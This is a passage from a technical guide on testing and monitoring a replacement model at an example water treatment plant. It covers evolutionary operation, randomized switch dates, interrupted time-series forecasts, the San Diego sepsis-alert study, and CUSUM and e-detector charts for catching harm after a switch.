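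The argument covers only mistakes that show up in the index and that the staff can undo. Cutting the safety allowance too far may not show up. Suppose a smaller allowance saves enough chemicals to raise the index by 1 point a day but doubles the rate of serious breaches, from 1 to 2 in 1,000 days. Even if the index falls by 200 points on the day of a breach, the extra breaches lower it by only 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 points a day on average. The smaller allowance therefore scores higher, and in later phases a further cut would score higher again. The staff would probably get no warning, since an 80-day phase at the doubled rate has an 85% chance of passing without a breach. They should set a minimum allowance on engineering grounds before the first phase and should not lower it in response to any result on the index.

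### Many settings at once

With *k* settings, a full EVOP cycle has 2ᵏ corners, which is 4 for two settings but 256 for eight. The *simplex method*, which Spendley and others introduced in 1962, needs far fewer runs. For two settings, operators start with a triangle of three points, discard the worst, and replace it with its mirror image across the line through the other two. With eight settings, they start with nine points. After that, each move takes only one new run.

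Rutten compared the two methods on a simulated process with a single peak, running each combination of conditions 30 times. The table shows the median number of measurements needed to reach 95% of the best possible result when each step was 5% of a setting's range. "High noise" is the noisiest condition in the study.

| Settings | Noise | EVOP | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 24 | 17 |
| 8 | None | 768 | 77 |
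| 2 | High | 172 | 195 (27 of 30 runs succeeded) |
| 3 | High | 376 | 19,416 (12 of 30 succeeded) |
| 8 | High | 2,560 | No run succeeded |

Simplex is clearly better when there is no noise, which makes it useful for computer models. But it reacts to single measurements, so one lucky reading can keep a poor point in place while the other points circle around it. EVOP averages over many runs and can estimate the noise, so it is the safer choice on a real plant with noisy daily results and small steps.

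Its 2,560 measurements for eight settings would still take seven years at one a day. Rutten therefore also tested designs that use only a fraction of the corners. With ten settings, a full set has 1,024 corners. A design that used 16 of them reached the target after a median of 99 phases under high noise, or 1,584 measurements.

The saving has a drawback that these simulations could not show. If the staff study three settings with four runs, they can't separate the effect of the third from the interaction between the first two. This did no harm in Rutten's simulated process, which had no interactions. It might do harm in a blend of two models, because the best safety allowance could easily depend on which model has the larger share. For a high-stakes plant, it seems about right to study two or three settings and test every combination of their high and low values.

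### How widely industry used it

In *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants* (1967), Bacon attributed EVOP's successful adoption in a variety of industries to its simplicity and low cost. But when Hahn and Dershowitz surveyed people about their experience with EVOP for *Evolutionary Operation To-Day* (1974), they found that industry used it much less than the respondents thought it should. Rutten reports that the most common reason was reluctance to disturb a process that was already working.

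Lowe's *Evolutionary Operation in Action* (1974) described applications in chemical manufacturing and asked why the method had not spread. According to Rutten's summary of Lowe's answer, supervisors would not accept any risk of substandard product, and they distrusted a statistical test when they could see no real difference in the figures. They usually insisted on the smallest change they could measure. That made the effects harder to see and the trials longer, which must have deepened their doubts.

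Rutten adds that models based on physical laws drew attention away from EVOP in the 1970s, and that companies may have kept using it without publishing. A search for publications from 2000 to 2014 found only about 100 on EVOP and more than 37,000 on *response surface methodology*, the related approach that makes large changes, usually in a laboratory.

Some published results are impressive. Rutten describes a manufacturer that raised the yield of an industrial enzyme by 45% by adjusting acidity, temperature and nutrients, and a latex producer that increased throughput by about 25%. Companies rarely publish failures, so these results are probably not typical. The runs within each phase are properly compared, but the total gain from the first phase to the last is a before-and-after comparison, with all its weaknesses. The example plant could avoid this by adding a sixth run to every cycle,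 using the old model alone at its original settings. This would lengthen the trial by a fifth but show how much the plant had gained.

Sensors and software have since removed much of the manual work. At one pet food factory, an automated version of the method adjusted two oven temperatures to control the moisture of the pellets. After 18 hours, when a rainstorm had raised the humidity, the moisture became unstable. The engineers found that how damp the pellets were when they reached the oven and how fast they moved through it now mattered more than the two temperatures.

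## When the switch can be made only once

Alternation and small steps both require the staff to bring the old model back, sometimes many times. If the old model runs on equipment that the plant is about to scrap, the staff can switch only once and get one before-and-after comparison. They can strengthen that comparison by choosing the switch date at random, updating separate parts of the system on different dates, or forecasting how the old model would have performed after the switch.

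### Drawing the switch date by lot

In 1975 the psychologist Eugene Edgington proposed listing the acceptable start dates for a treatment in advance and drawing one at random. The staff can then use the same randomization test as for alternating models, but with possible start dates instead of possible orders. For each date on the list, they subtract the average index before it from the average after it. The p-value is the share of listed dates that give a difference at least as large as the one for the date drawn.

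Michiels and Onghena work through an example with 26 measurements, at least three before the switch and three after, which leaves 21 possible dates for the switch. The treatment starts at the 13th measurement, and the average rises from 2.0 to 6.1. No other date gives such a large difference, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With only ten possible dates, the p-value could not fall below 0.1, however large the improvement. The plant therefore needs at least 20 dates to reach the 5% threshold, and it must be able to keep the old model running until the last of them.

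Choosing the switch date at random protects against coincidences. If new filters start up on 10 March, the draw has only a 1-in-20 chance of picking the same day. Randomizing the date doesn't help with anything that always accompanies the switch, such as operators watching the new model more closely.

The main weakness is low power. Michiels and Onghena simulated series of 30, 60, 90 and 120 measurements, with shifts of 1 or 4 standard deviations and various trends. No condition with 30 measurements reached 80% power. With at least five measurements on each side of the switch, 30 measurements leave only 21 possible switch dates, so the result is significant only if the real date shows a larger effect than all 20 others. Every condition that reached 80% had a shift of 4 standard deviations, which would be 40 points at the example plant. Going from 30 to 60 measurements raised the average power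 across all conditions from 17% to 25%, but going from 60 to 120 added less than half a percentage point.

The plant's figures show why small effects are hard to detect this way. Suppose the staff have 400 days of data and a list of 20 dates a week apart, and the new model takes over after day 200 and raises the index by 5 points. The expected difference is 5 points for the real date and 4.8 for the date a week later, which wrongly counts only seven of the new model's days as the old model's. Noise in those seven days can outweigh the 0.2-point gap, so the wrong date gives the larger difference about one time in three. By a rough calculation, the real date gives the largest difference of all 20 only about a quarter of the time. An ordinary comparison of two 190-day periods has 80% power, but it assumes that nothing except the model changed.

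### Why trends do so much damage

A steady trend does not cause false alarms in this test. Michiels and Onghena use the numbers 1 to 10 as an example of a steady rise with no treatment effect. An ordinary *t*-test comparing the first five with the last five gives a p-value of 0.0011. The randomization test gives a p-value of 1, because every possible switch date produces the same difference of 5. A steady trend adds its slope times half the length of the series to the difference, whatever the switch date.

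But a trend can hide a real effect. Suppose the plant's index is already rising by 2 points a month, and the staff collect data for a year. The trend adds 2 × 12 / 2 = 12 points to the difference at every date. If the new model is 5 points worse, the real date gives +7, and the other dates give values between 7 and 12. The real date then has the smallest difference, so a test that checks whether it has the largest will miss the harm. In the simulations with 60 measurements and equal trends before and after, the test detected a shift of 4 standard deviations 87% of the time when the shift was in the same direction as the trend and 0% of the time when it was in the opposite direction.

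The staff can avoid this by deciding beforehand to look for a fall and counting the dates that give an equally low or lower difference. The steady trend then cancels out. A trend that changes partway is a harder problem, because the difference varies from date to date for reasons unrelated to the model. When a moderate upward trend stopped at the switch, power was 52% for a large rise and 29% for a large fall. These simulated trends were steep, equivalent to 2.5 points a day at the plant, but a gentler trend can reduce power as much when the effect is small and the trial is long.

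Another remedy is to compare only the last three measurements before the switch with the first three after it, since a trend changes the measurements little in so short a time. With the moderate trend that had reduced the power to detect a large fall to 0%, this comparison raised the power to 80%. It works for large, sudden effects, but at the example plant the difference between two neighboring three-day averages has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 5-point change would be indistinguishable from noise.

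### The dispute over single switches

Methodologists disagree about whether a single switch is an experiment. *Single-case designs technical documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010), a set of standards for reviewers of education research, requires a study to demonstrate its effect at least three times. One baseline followed by one treatment does not qualify, because a single outside event could explain the result. Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that the number three is a convention with no formal basis. According to Michiels and Onghena, other guidelines call the design quasi-experimental or class it with case studies.

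Michiels and Onghena reply that a random start date makes the design a real experiment, though a weak one. They recommend designs with more phases when possible. But if reviewers dismissed every design with only one switch, researchers who study irreversible treatments would have little reason to run an experiment, and useful evidence would never be collected.

Some researchers object to drawing a random start date in advance because they prefer to start a treatment only once the baseline has settled. Edgington's answer was to randomize only part of the schedule. The plant's staff could wait until a bad run was over and then draw the switch date at random from the next 20 dates.

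If the index jumps on a date that the staff drew by lot, an outside cause is unlikely. If it doesn't jump, the staff have learned very little, because the test would probably have missed a 5-point change anyway. Levin, Ferron and Gafurov (2014) found in *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs* that also drawing the order of the two phases by lot greatly increases the test's power, but a plant that can't bring back the old model can't do this.

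### Updating one part at a time

The example plant has only one set of pumps, but some single deployments have parts that can switch at different times. A hospital could introduce a new model ward by ward. The wards don't have to be alike, because the staff compare each one with its own past. If each ward improves soon after its own switch, another cause would have to affect the wards on the same staggered dates to explain the improvements. Psychologists call this a *multiple-baseline* design, and Kratochwill and colleagues accept it if it has at least three staggered starts.

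In one version, the staff draw lots to assign each ward its own short range of possible dates, then draw a date within each range. Three wards with two dates each can be arranged in 3! × 2³ = 48 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.02. Two wards with three dates each allow only 18 arrangements, too few to reach the 5% threshold. The order should be random because if the staff chose the ward with the worst recent results to go first, regression to the mean would make the new model look good there.

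Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020) simulated this design in *Power of a randomization test*. They report that power with a single unit is close to zero unless the effect exceeds 1.5 standard deviations and there are more than 40 measurements, but that it can be very high with six units. The table starts with a favorable case and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Power |
|---|---|
| Six units, 60 measurements each, sudden effect of 1 standard deviation | 97% |
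| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 80% |
| 30 measurements each | 74% |
| Effect of 0.6 standard deviations | 70% |
| Effect of 0.3 standard deviations | 29% |
| Effect builds up over the first quarter of the new period | 40% |
| Effect builds up over the first half of the new period | 15% |

Averaged over all the designs tested, detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations with 80% power required eight to ten units. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, power was below 50% even with twelve units. The 5-point difference that matters at the example plant is 0.5 standard deviations, so detecting a similar effect in a hospital would require perhaps ten wards, and more if the daily results were autocorrelated.

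A gradual effect reduces power so much because a date later than the real switch gives a larger difference between "before" and "after." With the later date, the new model's first days, when the effect is still weak, fall in the "before" period. If the staff know roughly how long the effect takes to build up, they can leave out that many days after every date when they calculate the difference.

Staggering also requires that updating one ward has little effect on the others. Suppose the new model raises the index by 5 points in a ward that uses it, and by 2 points in wards that are still waiting, because doctors who work in several wards carry over what they learn. When a waiting ward switches, its index rises by only 3 points, which understates the benefit. Competition between wards makes the benefit look too large instead. If better warnings in the first wards fill the intensive-care beds,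 patients elsewhere wait longer and do worse. When those wards get the new model too, they recover, and the recovery looks like part of the benefit.

At each switch, the staff can check whether the index also jumps in wards that haven't switched. If it does, those wards are no longer a fair comparison. They can also check old records to see whether trouble in one ward usually spread to others. Staggering makes no sense when the model's main job is to coordinate the parts. A dispatch model that sends ambulances across regional borders can't deliver its full value while half the regions use the old one, and having two models assign the same ambulances could be worse than using either alone.

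### Forecasting what the old model would have done

If the system has only one part, the staff can use its past to forecast what the index would have been without the update. The simplest method, *interrupted time series* analysis, fits a level and a trend to the old model's data and extends them past the switch. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual index and the forecast.

*Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) describes a more flexible version, developed to measure the effects of advertising campaigns and product launches. It combines the past behavior of the series with other series that predicted it before the switch, and with any prior knowledge about the statistical model's parameters. The level and trend can drift over time, and the software can add a seasonal pattern. The method produces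 many plausible continuations of the series without the switch, and their spread gives an interval for the effect.

The example plant could use rainfall, river temperature and how muddy the river is upstream, but not the clarity of the treated water, because the new model affects it.

Good records can shorten the live test. Three years of data under the old model make the old average precise, so the same calculation as before gives about 103 days under the new model instead of 190. If the river data explain half of the index's variance, that falls to about 50 days.

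These figures assume that the plant's normal level stays constant. If it instead drifts by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of 1 point, drift alone would give a forecast of the next six months' average an error of about 1.6 points. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power requires a total error of at most 1.79 points, which leaves little room for ordinary noise. Waiting longer would increase the error from drift.

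The forecast also assumes that the relation between the river and the index stays the same after the switch, and that nothing else changes the index at that time without also showing up in the river data. *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, by Linden, describes a case where the second assumption fails. In July 2000, Florida stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. Motorcycle deaths had been falling for years, but they jumped immediately after the repeal and kept rising. Motorcycle registrations had also risen sharply, however, and deaths followed almost the same path in Nevada and North Carolina. Linden concluded that the repeal had not caused the increase, although a forecast based only on Florida's past deaths would have suggested that it had.

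### Testing the forecast with placebo dates

The staff can test a forecasting method on periods when the model did not change. They pick a *placebo date* in such a period and run the same analysis as if the new model had taken over that day. The estimated effect should be close to zero. With 20 such dates, the 95% intervals should exclude zero about once. If six of them exclude zero, the intervals are too narrow, and the staff should judge the real result against the spread of the placebo results instead. Using 20 separate periods of 100 days requires about five and a half years of records.

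An update may have had an effect even if a placebo test fails. In 1988 California voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax and funded campaigns against smoking. The measure probably worked, because cigarette sales then fell much faster in California than in Colorado, Idaho and Montana, which had matched it closely until then. Yet California's sales alone suggested little effect. Linden reports that sales per person had already shown breaks in 1983 and 1985, and that the trend from 1983 to 1989 was nearly the same as afterward. Even if a placebo test passes, it can't reveal an outside event that coincides with the real switch.

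### The sepsis alert in San Diego

Hospitals at UC San Diego used such a forecast to evaluate COMPOSER, a model that predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On 7 December 2022, the model began alerting nurses in two emergency departments when a patient was likely to develop sepsis within four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before that date with 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

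The forecast used monthly data and adjusted for factors including the season, trends, how busy the departments were, and patients' age, sex, other illnesses and COVID status. It predicted that without the alerts, 11.4% of the patients would have died in the hospital (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). In fact 9.5% died, which is 1.9 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner, which is a plausible explanation for the benefit.

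However, mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that it would have risen. A rise is reasonable, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the earlier period covered less than two years, all of it during the pandemic, so the model had very little data to learn a normal winter from. There was also too little data for a convincing placebo test, since a pretend start in December 2021 would have left only 11 months to forecast from.

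The interval is probably too narrow as well. The forecast implies about 131 deaths, and about 109 patients died. Chance alone would give a 95% interval of about ±21 deaths. The published interval is only about ±18, although it should also cover errors in the forecast.

The alerts may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and the alerts encouraged doctors to order both. The departments recorded 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 after, or about 110 more than expected over the 145 days. If these were mild cases who would have survived anyway, 109 of the other 1,042 patients died, or 10.5%, and the extra cases would account for about half of the estimated benefit. But winter could also explain the extra patients, and Boussina and colleagues found similar measures of illness severity in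 the two periods.

Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other hospital may have had illnesses that earlier treatment could not overcome. They also note that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew someone was observing them. Boussina and colleagues report no other improvement program at the time, but nurses received training and frequent feedback along with the alerts. Both departments started on the same day, so neither could be a comparison for the other. Starting one a few months earlier would have shown whether mortality was rising that winter without the alerts.

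The study gives moderate evidence that the alerts helped, but it tested introducing a model rather than replacing one. The departments had no COMPOSER alerts before, so the estimate includes the effects of the training and of having these alerts at all. Those benefits would already be in place before a switch to a retrained version, which could add only the effect of the difference between its alerts and the old model's.

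The hospitals have since developed a possible successor that adds a language model to read doctors' notes when the original model is unsure. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. During six weeks of shadow running, each version caught 71% of the sepsis cases among 754 emergency visits. Of the patients the original flagged, 25% had sepsis, compared with 58% of those the successor flagged. The researchers left the effect on patients to future studies.

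If the successor lowered mortality from 9.5% to 9.0%, a direct comparison would need about 53,000 sepsis patients under each version for 80% power. At eight patients a day, that would take about 18 years per version. The hospitals could measure false alarms and delays in giving antibiotics within weeks, but they would have to infer the effect on deaths from those.

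## Watching for harm after the switch

Once the new model is in charge, the plant may do worse from the day of the switch, or a fault may begin later on an unknown date, for example when a sensor starts to drift in the third month. To detect harm that began with the switch, the staff need a *sequential test*, which adds up all the evidence since then and lets them check it as they go. They also need *change detection* to catch faults that begin later, because it looks for a recent run of data that differs from what came before.

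A change detector would eventually detect a bad switch too, but it needs more data. Suppose the new model is 5 points worse, the staff know the old normal level from long records, and the days are independent. A sequential test with a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm detects the drop after about 24 days on average. A change detector with the same risk over 190 days takes about 41 days. It has to allow for a change on any of the 190 days, so it needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

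An alarm from either method is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to start the rollback plan. It doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because both methods only compare the periods before and after the switch.

### Why a daily 5% test fails

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary significance test every morning and raise an alarm the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. As with testing several outcomes, each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. For equally spaced tests on two identical treatments, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives an overall risk of 14% for five tests, 25% for 20, 37% for 100 and 53% for 1,000. With 190 daily tests, the plant's risk would be roughly 40%.

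Much of the risk of a false alarm from repeated checks comes early. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), checking the data 100 times gave a false alarm 37.6% of the time, and about half of those alarms came in the first tenth of the data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that if the testing never ends, a false alarm is certain in theory. The paper also tests a more careful rule, which stops only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the sample has reached the size a sample-size calculator gives for the effect observed so far. By 10,000 observations, the risk of a false alarm under this rule was still more than twice the intended level.

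Statisticians have warned about this since at least the 1940s, with little success. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant.

When staff test only for harm, some inflation of the false-alarm rate may be acceptable. *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020) simulated trials that tested for harm at every look. A one-sided 5% level gave a false alarm in about 20% of trials, and a 2.5% level in about 10%, but the 5% level also detected more real harm. If a false alarm only puts the plant back on the old model for a few days, a 20% rate might be reasonable. The staff should choose the rate they will accept in advance.

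### A test that allows daily looks

An anytime-valid test, like the intervals in DISCERN, keeps its error rate however often the staff check the results. Ramdas and colleagues explain this with a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets every day that the new model is worse, at odds that would be fair if the two models were equally good. If they are, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the staff raise an alarm when the gambler reaches $20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long they monitor the model.

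The best bet multiplies the money each day by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the day's result is if the new model is 5 points worse, divided by how probable it is if nothing has changed. Suppose the plant's normal index is 100 and the days are independent. A day at 90 multiplies the money by 1.45, a day at 100 by 0.88 and a day at 110 by 0.54. Eight days in a row at 90 would turn $1 into $20. If the model is 5 points worse, the money grows by about 13% on a typical day, which gives the average of 24 days.

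The same idea gives intervals for the difference between two models. Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, apply it to trials that alternate two treatments in one patient. They first simulated 1,000 trials of a treatment with no effect and ran an ordinary *t*-test after every block. After six blocks, 60% of the trials had produced a false alarm. Repeated testing alone would produce only about 15%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps that the test treated the ten readings in each block as independent.

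After *k* blocks, their anytime-valid interval is

average difference ± (1/*k*) × √[ ((*η*²*S* + 1) / *η*²) × log((*η*²*S* + 1) / *α*²) ]

Here *S* is the sum of the estimated variances of the blocks, *α* is the accepted error rate, and *η* is a constant that the staff choose beforehand to make the interval narrowest at a particular trial length. In simulated trials with a real effect, the interval first excluded zero after 31 to 33 blocks on average. In at least 96% of the trials, the interval contained the true effect at every look.

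An anytime-valid interval is wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which extends 1.96 × √*S* / *k* on each side of the estimate. With the best choice of *η*, it is 55% wider at the planned end of the trial. It is about 65% wider if the trial runs ten times as long as planned, and almost twice as wide if the staff check after a tenth of the planned time. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of blocks, so matching the ordinary interval takes about 2.4 times as many blocks. In the earlier example, the plant measured a gain of 1 point with an interval from −2.5 to +4.5. An interval 55% wider would run from about −4.4 to +6.4, barely enough to show that the new model was within the 5-point margin.

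The formula guarantees its error rate only for a large number of blocks, so the staff shouldn't rely on it when only a few blocks are complete. It also squares each block's average result, so the interval will be at least ten times wider if the staff enter raw index values near 100 than if they first subtract the normal level of 100.

If the staff can limit themselves to a few planned tests, they can use a *group-sequential* design, which fixes the dates in advance and adjusts the threshold for that number of tests. This design loses less of the ability to detect harm than anytime-valid tests do, because it uses more of the permitted 5% false-alarm rate. In the simulation where ordinary tests had a false-alarm rate of 37.6%, anytime-valid tests had a rate of only about 2%. However, with planned tests the staff can't add another one after a worrying night.

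### A CUSUM chart worked by hand

A sequential test is bad at detecting a fault that starts long after the test begins. After 100 normal days, the gambler's $1 has typically shrunk to a few millionths of a dollar. If the model then became 5 points worse, the gambler would need about 100 bad days to get back to $1. A *cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by discarding old evidence that the model was working normally.

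Each day, the staff calculate the shortfall, which is how many standard deviations the index is below normal. They add it to a running total and subtract a fixed *reference value*, here 0.5. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They raise an alarm when the total exceeds a *threshold*, here 5. In the following ten days at the example plant, a fault begins on day 4:

| Day | Index | Shortfall | Calculation | Total |
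|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 0.7 | 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 81 | 1.9 | 0.7 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 97 | 0.3 | 2.1 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 84 | 1.6 | 1.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 90 | 1.0 | 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 83 | 1.7 | 3.5 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 86 | 1.4 | 4.7 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 5.6 (alarm) |

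No single day comes close to the written plan's trigger of 30 points below normal, but together the days are convincing evidence of a shortfall. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures by Bourazas (2026), estimates the start of the trouble as the day after the chart's last zero, which here is day 4. The average shortfall since then is 0.5 + 5.6 / 7 = 1.3 standard deviations, or 13 points. That figure is probably too high, because the alarm is more likely after a run of bad luck.

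The reference value pulls the total down when nothing is wrong, so ordinary bad days don't accumulate. The best choice is half the shift the staff most want to detect, so 0.5 suits a drop of 1 standard deviation, or 10 points. Among all charts with the same rate of false alarms, the one with this reference value detects that drop soonest.

### False alarms and delay

The usual measure of a chart is its *average run length*, the mean number of days until it raises an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real drop. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the standard values for charts that watch for changes in both directions. They translate to the plant as follows, if the days are independent:

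| Drop in the index | Daily limit of 30 points | CUSUM (0.5 and 5) | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 days | 465 days | 430 days |
| 5 points | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 10 points | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

A daily limit detects a sudden collapse slightly sooner but a small, lasting drop much later. Many operators therefore run both charts, and the 30-point trigger in the plant's written plan can serve as the daily limit.

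The *head start* sets the total to half the threshold, here 2.5, at the moment of the switch. This makes the chart most sensitive when a new model is most likely to show a fault, and it causes only a few more false alarms. It is also useful after a repair, in case the repair didn't work.

If the staff watch only for drops, false alarms are half as frequent, averaging about one every 930 days, and the delays hardly change. The chart would still have about an 18% chance of a false alarm in the first 190 days.

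Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 3.5, the chart would detect a 10-point drop in about 7 days instead of 10, and a 5-point drop in about 22 days instead of 38. But it would raise a false alarm every 200 days instead of every 930. The plant could easily handle that rate if each alarm meant a day of investigation, but probably not if each one meant restoring the old model and restarting a trial.

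### When bad days come in runs

All these run lengths assume that days are independent, but the plant's days are not. Bourazas gives the example of a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations, which raises one every 38 when the autocorrelation is 0.5. An ordinary run of bad days raises the chart's total, just as a lasting drop would, and so can set off a false alarm. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) found the same problem in simulations of charts that follow several measures at once.

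*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes two usual remedies. One is to keep the original data and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. At the intended rate, three years of the old model's records would contain only about one false alarm, too few to set the threshold precisely. The staff would have to fit a statistical model to those records and use it to simulate thousands of years of data.

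The other remedy is to chart the *residuals*, the differences between each day's index and the value predicted from the day before. If yesterday's index was 90, the prediction for today, given the plant's autocorrelation, is 95, so an actual value of 93 counts as 2 points low instead of 7. The residuals are independent while nothing changes, so the standard tables apply again.

However, after the first day, residuals show only part of a lasting drop. If the new fault lowers the index by 10 points, the first day's residual is 10 points low on average. The next day's prediction already includes half of the drop, so that day's residual and all later ones are only 5 points low on average. An alarm is most likely on the first day, and after that, detection depends on accumulating evidence from a weaker signal.

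Larsen and colleagues propose a test that checks for this pattern of one large error followed by smaller ones at every possible start date in a recent window. In their simulations, it was about as fast as a well-tuned CUSUM chart but more likely to identify the correct start date. Knowing that date would help the staff work out whether the trouble began with the update or with a delivery of chemicals two days later.

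Autocorrelation reduces the information in the data, and no method can recover what is lost. At the plant, the sequential test needs about 72 days instead of 24 to detect a 5-point drop. The change detector with the same risk over 190 days needs about 98 days instead of 41.

### E-detectors

A standard CUSUM chart also requires the staff to know how the index varies when nothing is wrong, including how often extreme days occur. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) uses weaker assumptions instead, such as an upper and lower limit on each measurement.

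This method extends the betting game. Every day, a new gambler joins with $1 and bets that things have become worse since that day. The staff add up all the gamblers' money and raise an alarm when the total reaches *A* dollars. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the expected total after *n* days is at most the *n* dollars that the gamblers brought in. The average time until a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least *A* days, whatever the exact shape of the data.

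The same argument limits the risk of a false alarm over a short period. In the first *m* days, the gamblers bring in only *m* dollars, so the chance that the total reaches *A* is at most *m* / *A*. With *A* = 1,000, the risk is at most 3% over the first 30 days and 19% over the first 190.

In this game, knowing the switch date allows a much lower alarm threshold. A sequential test needs only the gambler who started on the day of the switch, so it can raise an alarm when that gambler has $20. If a new gambler starts every day, keeping the risk of a false alarm within 5% over 190 days takes a threshold of 190 / 0.05 = $3,800. A CUSUM chart in this version follows only the richest gambler, so at the same threshold it never raises an alarm sooner than a test that follows the gamblers' total money.

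Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using its winning or losing margin in each game. They defined a poor team as one with an average margin of −1 or lower and an improved team as one with an average above +1, and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set *A* to 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons, and the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

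The method doesn't require independent measurements, but each day's bet must be fair given everything that happened before it, so the staff still have to account for runs of bad days. After a day at 80, the staff expect a day at 90 even if the model is fine, so a gambler who bets on a value below 100 has an unfair advantage. They have to set each day's odds from the previous day's index, and the guarantee fails if their prediction is wrong.

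The staff must also specify what counts as normal and worse. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes this requirement. Their software repeats the game for every possible normal level and uses the smallest total, so it raises an alarm only when no single unchanged level plausibly fits all the data. The guarantees on the run length and the short-term risk are the same. After a long period without change, the delay is about log(*A*) divided by half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. With *A* = 1,000 and independent days, this is about 55 days for a 5-point shift and 14 days for a 10-point shift.

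This method suits a new model with no track record, because the staff don't need to know its normal level. But it only detects changes, so it will miss a model that is worse from the first day and stays that way. To catch such a model, the staff still need a sequential test against the old model's level. The main results also assume independent data, though an appendix extends the method to one simple kind of dependence.

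### Surgical deaths and model errors

In a hospital, the number of deaths depends on who is admitted as well as on the quality of care. *Risk-adjusted* charts, which surgeons use to follow deaths after operations, account for this by weighting each outcome according to the patient's expected risk. If the staff want to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with expected risk *p* adds log(2 / (1 + *p*)) to the chart's running total, and survival subtracts log(1 + *p*).

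If the patient's risk was 2%, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. If the risk was 40%, a death adds 0.36 and a survival subtracts 0.34. A surgeon who takes on difficult cases is therefore not penalized for expected deaths. The expected risk should always come from a score that is separate from the new model, because if the model overestimated everyone's risk, the deaths it caused would look expected.

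How well the chart works depends on how well the staff can define normal. *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) tried CUSUM charts on the amount of virus in sewage. One chart would take an average of 20 measurements to detect a rise from 43 to 47, and another would take 5 to detect a rise from 45 to 55. But the study presents this only as a proof of concept, because it had no objective way to define which periods were normal. The example plant is better placed to define normal because it has years of records under the old model.

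For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the staff can track its error rate. Suppose a biologist checks 20 random images a day from the algae model, which is normally wrong on 10% of them, and the staff would consider 15% harmful. The biologist should expect 2 errors a day at the normal rate and 3 at the harmful one. The CUSUM formula gives a reference value of 2.47 errors a day, about halfway between the two. If the alarm limit is set to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, detecting the harmful rate takes roughly three to four weeks.

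This chart does not raise an alarm over harmless changes. If autumn leaves turn the river brown, every image will look different, and a monitor that compares the images with last month's will raise an alarm. But if the model is still wrong on only 10% of the new images, the error chart will not. As with the labeling of disagreements, the biologist must choose the images for the error chart at random.

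### When the answers arrive late

Waiting for results to be confirmed delays every alarm, which matters most for the worst failures, which the chart could otherwise detect soonest. If a laboratory takes 14 days to confirm each result, a failure that the chart could have detected in 100 days takes 114, and one that it could have detected in three days takes 17.

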